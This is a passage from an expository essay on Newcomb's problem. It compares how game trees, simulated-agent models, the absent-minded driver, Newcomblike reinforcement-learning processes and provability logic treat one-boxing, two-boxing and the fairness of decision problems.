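Weber's being also predicts very accurately without knowing much about anyone. If it knows p, it fills the box at the start whenever p is above 0.001 and is always right. If it doesn't know p, and people's values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it can be right 99.9% of the time by assuming that everyone will one-box.

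This argument depends on the agent suspecting that the box might still change. In the standard story, Omega has already left, and someone who fully believes that has a p of 0 and should take both boxes. So Weber gives a slightly suspicious person a good reason to one-box, but that reason doesn't apply to someone who accepts the story as told.

### Fourny's perfect prediction

Fourny and his co-authors keep Omega's move in the past but drop most game theorists' assumption that if a player had chosen differently, everyone's earlier moves would have been the same. Fourny and his colleagues assume instead that the earlier players would have foreseen the different choice and acted accordingly.

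Suppose Peter and Mary both know that the game will end with Mary cheating. Peter would then refuse to trade, since 0 is better than −1, and Mary would never get the chance to cheat. Foreseeing the cheating would prevent it, so they rule that outcome out. Peter can then either refuse, which gives him 0, or trade with a Mary who keeps her word, which gives him 1. He trades, she keeps her word, and they get 1 each. This outcome is the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. Fourny and colleagues prove that there is exactly one in every finite game without chance moves, hidden moves or ties between a player's payoffs, and that no other outcome is better for both players.

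Newcomb's problem does have a hidden move. Fourny (2019), in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, extends the idea to such games, though sometimes no outcome survives. The method in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* is to strike out any outcome that gives a player less than they could have guaranteed themselves, and then to repeat this with the outcomes that are left. With Weber's payoffs for Omega, it works as follows:

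- The agent can guarantee $1,000 by taking both boxes, so strike out taking one box and finding it empty.
- One-boxing now guarantees $1,000,000, so strike out taking both boxes for $1,000. Leaving the box empty now guarantees Omega a correct prediction, so strike out the outcome with $1,001,000 as well.
- The only outcome left is taking one box and finding the million.

This isn't quite a legitimate use of the method, since Fourny rules out ties and Omega is indifferent between its two ways of being right. The tie matters because if Omega even slightly preferred correctly predicting two-boxing to correctly predicting one-boxing, the method would eliminate the last outcome as well, leaving none.

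*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* traces the whole dispute to the problem's failure to specify what Omega would have predicted if the agent had chosen differently. CDT holds the prediction fixed, while Fourny assumes that Omega would still have been right, though he doesn't think the choice causes the earlier prediction. He compares the two to entangled particles, where a different measurement on one side would have gone with a different measurement on the other, even though neither affects the other.

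A two-boxer will ask what stops Mary from cheating once Peter has handed over his goods. Fourny and colleagues answer that she rules it out herself, because if she were going to cheat, Peter would have foreseen it and kept his goods. But he has already handed them over, and she would get 2 instead of 1 by cheating. Two-boxers make the same objection to leaving the $1,000 behind. The equilibrium extends one-boxing to many other games but gives two-boxers no new reason to accept it, and Fourny and colleagues themselves regard both ways of reasoning as rational.

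### Does every formalization make the problem trivial?

Some forum writers claim that any serious formalization of Newcomb's problem reduces to one of two trivial ones, either "you choose first", so you should one-box, or "Omega chooses first", so you should two-box. The two trees above seem to support this claim, as does Wolpert and Benford's analysis.

But here is a formalization that doesn't collapse. Nature first gives each person a disposition, with half of people disposed to one-box and half to two-box. Omega examines each person, reads their disposition correctly 95% of the time and fills the box accordingly. The person then chooses, and 95% of people act in line with their disposition. Omega's prediction is correct if it reads the disposition correctly and the person follows it, or if both of these go wrong:

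0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

Omega moves before the agent and correctly predicts 90.5% of one-boxers and 90.5% of two-boxers. One-boxers receive $905,000 on average and two-boxers receive $96,000. Yet every one-boxer would have received $1,000 more by taking both boxes, because changing the act alone wouldn't have changed Omega's prediction.

This is an ordinary kind of model. Sjölander writes decision problems as sets of equations, one for each variable, and uses an example in which a gene makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. In the model above, the disposition corresponds to the gene and the prediction corresponds to the cancer. All the probabilities are specified and consistent, but EDT still recommends one-boxing and CDT two-boxing.

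The forum claim is right that a complete tree and a method for solving it will usually produce a definite answer. In this model, backward induction at the person's final node gives two-boxing. But the answer depends on the method as well as the tree. Fourny's method gives one-boxing even though Omega moves first, so the order of moves doesn't determine the answer by itself. Other trees are also possible. Weber's model mixes the two orders, and if Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, the tree needs a node for the copy too.

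### The payout rule as a tree

Removing Omega's mistakes from the agent-first tree leaves the payout rule's two payments, which is why the rule makes one-boxing look so obvious. But the agent moves at the root of that tree, and the payout rule includes no such move. In the hypothetical version, Nature moves at the root by assigning the dispositions, and the agent has no node in the tree.

We could also try to reach the payout rule from the Omega-first tree by deleting the agent's later move. Each of Omega's branches led to two leaves, so we have to pick one leaf for each branch. The payout rule keeps the $1,000,000 where the box is full and the $1,000 where it is empty. These are the payoffs of someone who takes one box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty.

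An agent who can't see into the box can't follow that plan, because the two nodes are in the same information set and the agent has to make the same move at both. The game gives the payout rule's pair of payments only if we assume that the agent's move will match Omega's on either branch, and two-boxers dispute that assumption.

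## Game trees in which the agent decides twice

If Omega predicts by running a perfect copy of the agent and watching what it does, the agent's move is certain to match the prediction, as long as the agent doesn't act at random. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, by the forum writer cousin_it (2014), describes a kind of game tree that can represent this. UDT is updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. A UDT agent picks the strategy with the highest expected payoff judged from the start of the problem, and doesn't revise that judgement based on what it observes later.

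These trees have one player, who moves at the decision nodes. At a chance node, each branch has a fixed probability. A strategy is a policy that covers every information set. All of this is standard, but cousin_it also allows imperfect recall, so the player may not be able to tell from their current information set which ones they have already been through. A path can pass through the same information set twice.

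That makes it possible to give Omega's simulation of the agent a decision node of its own. In Newcomb's problem, the order of events is then:

1. The simulated agent takes one box or both.
2. Omega fills the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and leaves it empty otherwise. Omega is only following a rule here, so it doesn't need a node.
3. The real agent takes one box or both.

The tree has three decision nodes: one for the simulated choice, one for the real choice with a full box, and one for the real choice with an empty box. The agent can't tell them apart, so all three belong to one information set.

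| Simulated choice | Real choice | Payoff | Can a pure strategy reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| One | Both | $1,001,000 | No |
| Both | One | $0 | No |
| Both | Both | $1,000 | Yes |

A pure strategy involves no randomness, so it assigns a single move to the whole information set. The only two pure strategies here are taking one box, which yields $1,000,000, and taking both, which yields $1,000. To get $1,001,000, the agent would have to take one box in the simulation and both in reality, and it can't follow that plan without knowing whether it is in the simulation.

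These are the payout rule's two payments, but here the agent still has a choice to make, and the tree includes the other two leaves. Only an assumption about what the agent knows prevents it from reaching them. Someone who rejects that assumption can put the simulated choice in a separate information set. The agent can then plan to take one box there and both boxes later, and so receive $1,001,000.

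### The absent-minded driver

The method comes from economics. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a driver who sits in a bar late at night, planning the trip home by highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0, the second leads home, which is worth 4, and driving past both leads to a motel worth 1. The driver is absent-minded and knows that, at an exit, they won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether they have already passed one.

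A driver who plans to exit gets 0, and one who plans to keep going gets 1. To get home, the driver must keep going at the first intersection and exit at the second, but both intersections are in the same information set. So no pure strategy gets the driver home, just as no pure strategy earns $1,001,000 from Omega.

The driver can do better by tossing a coin at each intersection. This leads to the disastrous area half the time, home a quarter of the time and the motel a quarter of the time, for an average of 1.25. More generally, a driver who keeps going with probability p at each intersection has an expected payoff of

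4 × p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when p is 2/3, so the best plan is to exit with probability 1/3, which yields 4/3 on average.

Piccione and Rubinstein examined what happens once the driver sets off. Suppose the driver can't randomize and so plans to keep going. On reaching an intersection, the driver thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off now seems worth 2, the average of 0 and 4, which is better than the motel. The driver wants to abandon the plan even though they always knew they would reach an intersection and their preferences haven't changed.

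Economists disagreed about how serious this is. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but find no inconsistency between the two. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* attributes the problem to the tree and argues that an information set shouldn't contain two decision nodes on the same path. That rule would also exclude the tree for Newcomb's problem.

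The driver's difficulty doesn't carry over to Newcomb's problem. Suppose an agent has planned to one-box, thinks it equally likely that it is in the simulation or in reality, and considers switching to two-boxing from now on. Switching leads to $1,000 if it is in the simulation and $1,001,000 if it is in reality. The average is $501,000, less than the $1,000,000 it gets by keeping to the plan.

Nobody forgets anything in Newcomb's problem, so it may also seem odd to apply a model of forgetfulness to it. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation of the model, from Isbell in 1957, that fits better. In that interpretation, the decision maker is an organization that gives the same instructions to several employees who act at different times. The simulated agent and the real agent in Newcomb's problem are like two employees who have identical instructions and cannot communicate.

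### Randomizing once or at every node

The driver's coin helps only if they toss it again at each intersection. A player using a **mixed strategy** picks a pure strategy at random at the start and follows it throughout. A driver using one either takes the first exit or passes both, so they can't average more than 1. A player using a **behavioral strategy** randomizes separately each time they reach an information set. Piccione and Rubinstein show that a behavioral strategy can beat every pure strategy only if some path visits the same information set twice. cousin_it's model allows behavioral strategies.

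In Newcomb's problem, the agent decides twice, once in simulation and once in reality, but randomizing doesn't help. Suppose the agent decides by tossing a fair coin. If one toss settles both choices, the agent gets $1,000,000 half the time and $1,000 half the time. If the simulated agent and the real agent toss separately, each of the four leaves has a 25% chance. The average is $500,500 either way.

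The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the general formula in a blog post (Aaronson, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*). An agent that one-boxes with probability p, against a predictor that fills the box with the same probability, has an expected payoff of

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

The average payoff in the tree is highest when the agent always one-boxes. The payout rule would pay the same average if Omega predicted one-boxing with probability p. So the tree and the payout rule agree on averages even for agents that randomize, although in the tree some of those agents leave with $1,001,000 or with nothing.

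In a comment on cousin_it's post, Scott Garrabrant objected to taking behavioral strategies for granted. Suppose Omega simulates an agent choosing between two boxes and puts a dollar in whichever box it predicts the agent won't pick. A deterministic computer program always picks the same box as its simulation, so it never gets the dollar. A mixed strategy doesn't help, because the simulated and real choices still match. An agent that can toss a separate coin at each node gets the dollar half the time.

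Garrabrant therefore considered it an empirical question which kind of strategy an agent can use. The answer depends on whether the agent has a source of randomness that the simulation doesn't reproduce, and Garrabrant didn't know whether humans have one. He suggested adding the coin to the tree explicitly, as an option that leads to a chance node. cousin_it accepted the distinction but kept the model, because the absent-minded driver is the only puzzle in the post that needs randomness.

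The distinction can matter in Newcomb's problem if Omega runs more than one simulation. Neal considers an Omega that simulates the agent three times and predicts the majority choice. A single two-boxing simulation doesn't change the prediction, so the agent can gain from a small chance of two-boxing. The agent does best by one-boxing with a probability of about 99.98%, which earns eight cents more on average than always one-boxing. Neal argues that it is a mistake to treat the simulations and the real person as one person who must always make the same choice, because they can gain by choosing differently.

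### Whose choice is the simulated one?

Drawing the prediction as a decision node assumes that Omega predicts by running the agent and that the simulated choice is the agent's own.

An earlier forum post, AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, explains what the second assumption involves. It begins with a tree in which Omega has its own kind of node, where the branch depends on the player's strategy even if the player hasn't acted yet. AlephNeil then argues that this node is equivalent to a decision node in the player's own information set. The argument relies on the view that a person does not differ in principle from an automaton that functions identically. People who reject that view have no reason to replace Omega's node with one of the player's.

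The best strategy depends on this step, as AlephNeil's treatment of the smoking lesion shows. This problem is Sjölander's smoking example with a lesion instead of a gene, and smoking itself is harmless. The tree is almost the same as the one for Newcomb's problem, with the lesion in Omega's place, but AlephNeil gives the lesion a chance node because it doesn't respond to the player's strategy. The best strategy is then to smoke. If Omega based its prediction on a gene or a brain scar, then by the same reasoning the prediction would be a chance node, the agent would decide only once, and the best strategy would be to two-box.

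So the tree can't show which of these cases Newcomb's problem resembles. A commenter on cousin_it's post, lackofcheese, conceded that people can agree on the best strategy for a given diagram but still need a theory to decide which diagram to draw.

Aaronson argues that Omega has to run a simulation to be reliable. Someone facing the boxes could let the choice depend on anything. In Aaronson's example, the person's mind wanders to a summer camp, a counsellor called Andrew and a hidden candy bar. The names have 27 letters in total, an odd number, so the person takes one box. To predict that, Omega would have to reproduce the whole train of thought. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it could predict everything else about the person.

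A reader named Wolfgang replied that Omega has to predict only one choice, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Wolfgang also imagined Aaronson's solution becoming famous. Omega could then check whether a person knew and accepted the solution, without simulating anyone, and the person would be better off taking both boxes.

Neal thinks ordinary statistics about groups of people are enough to create the conflict between EDT and CDT. But he thinks accuracy of around 99.99% would require a detailed simulation, since some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory comes back to them or their pencil breaks. If Neal is right, the tree with two decisions suits the nearly perfect Omega of most retellings, but not an Omega that is only fairly good at predicting.

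### Can the real agent tell that it is real?

A defender of CDT might say that the information set is a mistake because the real agent knows which node it occupies. It is standing in front of actual boxes that Omega has already filled, so the dominance argument applies.

The usual answer is that a good enough simulation of the agent has all the same evidence as the real agent, including seeming to see two boxes and remembering Omega leaving. Aaronson imagines someone pinching themselves to prove they are real, and points out that the simulated person does the same. If the real agent could notice something that the simulated agent couldn't, the two would be in different situations, and Omega couldn't be sure they would choose alike.

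Once the agent is unsure, CDT can recommend one-boxing without any influence on the past. Aaronson returned to the idea in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), where the simulated agent's decision affects the predictor in an ordinary causal way. Neal works out the gain from one-boxing instead of two-boxing:

| If the agent is | Effect of one-boxing | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Omega fills the real box | +$1,000,000 |
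| Real | The agent leaves the visible money behind | −$1,000 |

If the agent is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, one-boxing gains $499,500 on average. By the same calculation, one-boxing is better as long as the probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

A UDT agent reaches the same conclusion by comparing whole strategies instead, and "take one box" beats "take both" by $999,000. Neal explains that this is exactly twice $499,500 because there are two choosers, each contributing half of the gain. The CDT agent assumes it controls only one of the two choices and holds the other fixed, whereas the UDT agent treats its strategy as determining both.

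Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend this to an Omega that makes mistakes. To model 75% accuracy, they have Omega toss a coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box accordingly. On heads, it fills the box at random. Each of the four leaves can now be reached by a pure strategy, because Omega's guess after heads can be wrong. One-boxers average $750,000 and two-boxers $251,000, as in Newcomb's problem at that accuracy. The payout rule would give $750,250 and $250,750.

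In this version, Omega runs a simulation only half the time, so there is one chooser after heads and two after tails. Philosophers disagree about how to assign probabilities in such cases. One method gives the agent a 1/4 chance of being the simulation, and another gives it 1/3. Both are far above 1 in 1,001, so CDT recommends one-boxing under either.

The argument is weak if the simulated agent cares only about its own future. That agent will probably cease to exist when the simulation ends, so it gets no benefit from the million and has no reason to fill the box for someone else. CDT then recommends two-boxing again. Neal finds it bizarre that the simulated agent would be indifferent to the real one, since the two have nearly the same thoughts and the simulated agent can never rule out being the real one.

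The simulation must also be conscious. Neal assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation would be, but acknowledges that some philosophers would call it a "zombie" that processes information without experiencing anything. If it is a zombie, anyone who is sure that they have experiences would know that they are not the simulation, and Neal thinks they should two-box. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with Omega's prediction even if Omega doesn't simulate anyone, on the grounds that only behaviour or function matters. This is close to AlephNeil's assumption about automata, and a two-boxer can reject it for the same reason.

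Neal also accepts that this uncertainty may break the rules of Newcomb's problem. The agent is supposed to know that Omega has already filled the boxes, and someone who might be a simulation doesn't know that. Neal concludes that if the rule is strict, a nearly perfect Omega is impossible, so the case in which one-boxing looks most attractive can't arise.

Some prediction rules don't fit the model at all. Cooper and colleagues show that simulations can at least approximate any rule under which Omega's behaviour varies continuously with the agent's probability of one-boxing. Nozick's rule for people who randomize isn't continuous, because Omega leaves the box empty if there is even a tiny chance of two-boxing. A finite number of simulations would usually miss a chance that small.

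### An agent that can predict Omega

The tree also assumes that the agent can't work out what Omega predicted. Gary Drescher's problem "agent simulates predictor" drops this assumption. The agent has far more computing power than Omega, so it can calculate Omega's prediction before choosing. Once it knows what is in the opaque box, it takes both boxes, since that earns $1,000 more. Omega can't simulate such a powerful agent, but it can foresee this simple conclusion. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent seems to miss out on the million because of its extra computing power.

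*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise with two programs that search for mathematical proofs. Omega searches for a proof of what the agent will do. The agent searches for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then to $1,000,000, and then to each lower payoff in turn. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. The programs use two sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic and the stronger set theory ZFC, which can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

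In the first case, Omega uses Peano arithmetic, and the agent uses ZFC but checks only proofs up to a certain length. The agent can prove that Omega's prediction will be correct. It therefore proves that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, takes one box and finds it full.

The second case swaps the two systems. Omega now searches for proofs in ZFC up to a limited length, while the agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic with no limit. The agent can trace Omega's whole search and find out whether the box is full, but it can't prove from its own axioms that Omega's reasoning is sound. It treats the contents as settled and takes both boxes. Omega proves that the agent will take both and leaves the box empty. A commenter remarked that two-boxing might even be right for an agent that has no proof that its predictor is consistent.

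cousin_it says that the tree can't capture this problem, because the agent's uncertainty is logical. It is like being unsure about a distant digit of pi, where the answer already follows from what one knows and only the calculation is missing. In a game tree, an information set fixes what the player knows at a given point. Thinking for longer isn't a move, so it can't take the player from one information set to another.

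In the comments, lackofcheese tried to draw the problem anyway, giving the agent separate information sets for the two possible predictions, as if both boxes were transparent. This requires specifying what Omega predicts for an agent that always does the opposite of the prediction. If y is the probability that Omega predicts one-boxing for such an agent, one-boxing whatever the prediction is best unless y is above 1,000/1,001. cousin_it was unconvinced and replied that logical uncertainty needs its own theory and can't be hidden behind a diagram.

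A commenter on *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* suggests playing the game many times. If Omega can see the earlier rounds, it can learn what the agent tends to do without having to out-calculate the agent. An agent that keeps one-boxing will eventually find the box full, whatever its source code.

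## Payoffs that depend on actions, policies or types

An agent that keeps one-boxing eventually finds the box full because Omega responds to what the agent does, regardless of how it decided. Other payout rules depend on less than the agent's actions, or on more. The rule "Omega pays people it predicts would one-box" doesn't specify what Omega looks at.

Maya's neighbour could lend her the car under three kinds of rule:

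- The payoff depends on the act alone if the neighbour lends Maya the car whenever she asks and charges her $40 whenever she returns it with an empty tank.
- The payoff depends on the act and the policy if the neighbour still charges the $40, but lends her the car only after guessing that she would refill it.
- The payoff depends on her type if the neighbour lends the car only to people over twenty-five, or only to people who refill the tank out of habit and not because they have weighed up the cost.

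The rule about habit concerns Maya's algorithm, the procedure she uses to make decisions. She might refill the tank every time she borrows a car and still not get the car under this rule, because she refills it for the wrong reason.

Yudkowsky classifies problems by which facts about an agent are needed to work out its payoff. In an action-determined problem, the only such facts are acts the agent has already performed. In a decision-determined problem, they can also include what the agent chooses at a decision it actually faces at some point in the problem. Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the agent's choice matters both when it collects the money and earlier, when Omega fills the box.

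A track record can't settle whether a problem's payoffs depend on actions, policies or types. Even if the rule pays by genes, people who acted alike might always have received the same amount because they all had the same gene.

According to Yudkowsky, no agent can systematically outperform a CDT agent on an action-determined problem, because an agent's traits affect its payoff only through its acts. For decision-determined problems, he imagines an agent called Gloria, who works out the expected payoff of being someone who makes each choice and picks the choice with the highest payoff. If Omega is 90% accurate, she expects $900,000 from being a one-boxer and $101,000 from being a two-boxer, so she one-boxes. Nobody can systematically do better than Gloria on these problems if she knows exactly how payoffs depend on choices. But this follows almost directly from how Yudkowsky defines her,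 and he doesn't take it to prove that she is rational.

### Fair problems

Writers on FDT call a problem fair if the payoffs depend on agents' choices and policies and not directly on their algorithms. Arbital's *Fair problem class* illustrates this with two offers. The fair offer pays an agent $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y. The unfair offer pays $10 for choosing X *because* X comes first in the alphabet, and nothing for choosing X for any other reason, such as wanting the money.

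An agent that wants money can do well under the first offer by choosing X. Under the second, it gets nothing even though it makes the same choice as the alphabetical agent. Few people would conclude from this that choosing alphabetically is a better way to make decisions.

An ordinary payoff table assumes that a problem is fair in this sense. Its rows list acts, so there is nowhere to record that two agents who perform the same act receive different amounts because they reasoned differently.

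Nozick's stipulation about coin tosses is harder to classify. Yudkowsky says that Nozick's original problem isn't decision-determined, because it penalises someone who one-boxes on the toss of a coin. But if a policy can include probabilities, the coin-tosser has a different policy from someone who is sure to one-box. Omega can then treat them differently without looking at their algorithms, so the original problem is fair by that standard.

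### Newcomblike decision processes

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical model of problems whose payoffs depend on policies. In one example, the makers of a self-driving car test it by having it drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving may perform better. Once many careful cars are on the road, people learn that they rarely take risks and start cutting them off, so their journeys take longer even though they make the same manoeuvres as before.

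The usual model in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, can't easily represent this. In that model, called a Markov decision process, the probabilities of each reward and each new situation depend only on the current situation and the action. A Newcomblike decision process lets them depend on the policy as well. It consists of:

- a finite set of states S and a finite set of actions A
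- a transition function T(s, a, π), which gives the next state when an agent with policy π takes action a in state s
- a reward function R(s, a, s′, π), which gives the reward for moving from s to s′ in that way
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less

T and R can both involve chance, and they must cover actions that the policy never takes. A model of Newcomb's problem must therefore state what an agent that always one-boxes would get if it took both boxes. The payout rule leaves out this $1,001,000 cell.

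Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has only one state. The probability that the opaque box is full equals the probability that the agent's policy one-boxes.

| | Box full (probability p) | Box empty (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 15 | 5 |

Under any given policy, one-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5, so two-boxing is always better by 5. But the average for the policy as a whole is

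p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

This is highest when p is 1. An agent that always one-boxes earns 10 per round, and one that always two-boxes earns 5.

Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which estimate how much each action earns and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a **ratifiable** policy, one under which no available action earns more on average than the actions the policy chooses. The proof assumes that the learner eventually stops choosing actions with lower estimates, except as occasional experiments, and that its estimates become accurate if it settles.

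The only ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem is to always two-box. Suppose a learner one-boxes 99% of the time. One-boxing earns it 9.9 on average and two-boxing earns 14.9, so when it tries two-boxing, it starts to two-box more. The predictor then fills the box less often, but two-boxing still earns 5 more than one-boxing, so the learner keeps shifting towards it until it earns about 5 per round instead of 10. It can avoid this only if it stops experimenting while it is still one-boxing.

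A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, a person can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the person will be. Bell and colleagues have Death read the person's policy, so choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that always favours one action and only occasionally tries the other can't settle on that policy.

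Some learners vary their probabilities more gradually. In simulations of a version of Death in Damascus where dying in Aleppo is less bad, these learners reliably found the best mixture if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which such learners almost surely never settle.

We can put the payout rule into the same model by making the reward 10 if Omega predicts one-boxing and 5 if it predicts two-boxing, whatever the agent does. Each action then earns 5 + 5p, so the policy as a whole earns the same as it does in Newcomb's problem. Every policy is now ratifiable, because the two actions always earn the same. Comparing actions therefore gives a learner no incentive to move towards either two-boxing or one-boxing, even though moving towards one-boxing could double its reward.

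These results depend on Omega predicting the policy. Bell and colleagues point out that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, Omega predicts the act with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. An ordinary Markov decision process can represent those versions. If Omega is accurate enough, the learner's one-boxing rounds pay more on average than its two-boxing rounds, so it learns to one-box. A defender of CDT would reply that these averages don't show whether the act caused the reward or was only correlated with it.

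### A predictor that reads the policy imperfectly

Now suppose that Omega reads the agent's policy but sometimes makes mistakes. With accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, it predicts one-boxing with probability

s = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

If α is 1, s equals p. If α is 0.5, s is always 0.5, so the prediction does not depend on the agent.

With the usual sums of money, the agent gets the million with probability s and the visible thousand with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is therefore

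E(p) = s × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

Substituting for s and collecting the terms that contain p gives

E(p) = $1,000,000 × (1 − α) + $1,000 + p × [$1,000,000 × (2α − 1) − $1,000].

This is a straight line in p, so the best policy is at one end. The agent should always one-box if the expression in square brackets is positive, which happens when α is above 0.5005, and always two-box if α is below that.

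This is the same threshold as for an Omega that predicts acts, but α doesn't measure how often the prediction matches the act. Suppose Omega reads policies perfectly and the agent one-boxes 90% of the time. Omega then predicts one-boxing 90% of the time, but if the agent randomizes independently of the prediction, the prediction and the act match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. If the agent one-boxes half the time, they match half the time.

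The distinction also affects EDT. Suppose an agent is certain that its policy is to one-box half the time. Only the policy is evidence about the prediction, so the agent already knows that the box has a 50% chance of being full, and seeing which act it performs doesn't change that chance. One-boxing on this occasion is worth $500,000 and two-boxing is worth $501,000, so even EDT recommends two-boxing.

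*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports an experiment with this kind of Omega. The visible box held $1, and the opaque box held $10 or nothing.

| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $10 | $0 |
| Two-box | $11 | $1 |

With these payoffs, the expected payoff is 10(1 − α) + 1 + p(20α − 11), so one-boxing is the best policy when α exceeds 0.55. The threshold is higher than usual because the large prize is only ten times the small one. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy on both sides of the threshold and earned the highest possible average payoff.

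An infra-Bayesian agent judges a policy by its worst expected result across a set of possible environments. Here the agent knew which environment it was in, so the worst-case rule made no difference. The experimenters had given it the payoff table and Omega's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and its beliefs never changed. In each round, it calculated the value of every policy on a list and used the best one to choose an act. The experiment shows that a program can carry out the calculation above, but not that the program could discover the advantage of one-boxing from experience.

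The agent ends up one-boxing, unlike Bell and colleagues' learners, because it assigns values to policies while they assign values to actions. Learners can also assign values directly to policies, and Bell and colleagues mention earlier research that usually found that such learners settle on the policy with the highest average payoff.

### What Omega looks at under the payout rule

The payout rule is fair if Omega pays people according to what it predicts they would choose, since anyone with the same policy then receives the same amount. It is unfair if Omega inspects people's algorithms and pays, for example, $1,000,000 to followers of EDT and $1,000 to followers of CDT.

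These two rules could pay the same people the same sums for years, but they differ when someone's choice isn't typical of their theory. A follower of CDT might one-box because she has promised her sister not to take the extra thousand and cares more about the promise than the money. She gets $1,000,000 if Omega pays by predicted choice and $1,000 if it pays by theory. The payout rule seems to be meant in the first sense, but someone who shortens it to "Omega rewards one-boxers" could easily mean either.

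*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post defending FDT, describes beings that give a million to users of one particular decision theory. It remarks that such a case doesn't need the first box, which holds the thousand. Without that box, the payout looks more like a reward for following the right theory than it does in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky's definition is stricter than Arbital's because it requires the agent to face the decision that Omega predicts. This requirement distinguishes the versions of the payout rule.

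| Version | What determines the payment | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Program version | The program the person submitted | Act alone, from the point of view of the person submitting it |
| Idle-choice version | The button Omega predicts the person will press | Policy, and decision-determined |
| Hypothetical version | What the person would do with boxes they never see | Policy, but not decision-determined |
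| Payment by theory | The agent's algorithm | Type |

The hypothetical version is fair by Arbital's definition because a policy covers situations that never arise. But like Newcomb's Revenge, it fails Yudkowsky's test, because nobody faces the decision that determines who gets the million.

### A fair problem that one program must lose

A problem can satisfy the definition of fairness even though a particular program is bound to lose. Let X be a program that doesn't randomize. Omega offers each agent a red button and a blue button, and pays $1,000,000 to any agent that presses a different button from the one X presses when given the same offer.

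Suppose X presses red. Anyone who presses blue gets the million, and anyone who presses red gets nothing. Omega doesn't look at anyone's algorithm, so the problem is fair. But X can't win, because it can't choose differently from itself. A one-line program that always presses blue beats X, however sophisticated X is.

X can't get around this by working out which button pays. If it concluded that it would press red, and therefore that blue would pay, it would want to press blue, but then red would pay. Other agents can take advantage of finding out what X does, but X can't act on that information without making it false. So agents can face the same payoffs but differ in their ability to find out what those payoffs are. Gloria's guarantee assumes full knowledge of how payoffs depend on choices, so it doesn't cover X.

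The case resembles Garrabrant's problem about a dollar in one of two boxes, except that Omega compares every agent with X rather than with a simulation of that agent.

If X could toss a coin that Omega couldn't predict, X would win half the time. But Omega could offer more buttons and pay only for the one X is least likely to press. With ten buttons, X would win at most 10% of the time, while an agent that knew X's probabilities could win every time.

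The forum writer drnickbone used this kind of problem to argue that every decision theory fails at some fair problem where a simple alternative succeeds. Benja Fallenstein made the argument precise in 2015 using provability logic, a formal language for reasoning about what a set of axioms can prove. *A primer on provability logic* introduces the methods.

In Fallenstein's model, an agent is a list of statements, one for each available action, exactly one of which is true. A decision theory takes a problem and produces an agent, and it can use only facts about what is provable about that problem. A problem P takes an agent and produces an outcome. Fallenstein calls it extensional if, for any agents a and b,

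(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

In words, if two agents perform the same action, they get the same outcome. This is the formal counterpart of fairness.

Fallenstein then constructs an "evil" problem for any given decision theory T:

1. The problem determines what T would do when faced with this same problem. This sounds circular, but a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is exactly one answer.
2. It compares that action with the action of the agent it is dealing with.
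3. If the actions match, the agent gets the second-best outcome. If they differ, it gets the best.

The problem is provably extensional, but T always gets the second-best outcome. This result holds for every decision theory the model can express, including its version of UDT.

However, for every provably extensional problem, some finite set of true axioms would allow this version of UDT to get the best outcome. This is consistent with the existence of evil problems because adding axioms produces a different decision theory, which avoids the old theory's evil problem but has one of its own. Even this weaker guarantee covers only problems that run the agent and respond to its action. It fails for some simple problems that predict the action by searching for a proof, and for one pair of such problems, no single theory in the model can do as well as possible on both.

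If T presses red, the evil problem for T has the same payoffs as an ordinary offer to pay more for pressing blue. To exclude the evil problem for singling out one theory but keep the ordinary offer, a definition of fairness would have to cover how the payoffs are specified as well as what they depend on. Under the current definition, nobody can defend FDT by claiming that it does at least as well as every rival on every fair problem.

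### Is the class drawn to suit the theory?

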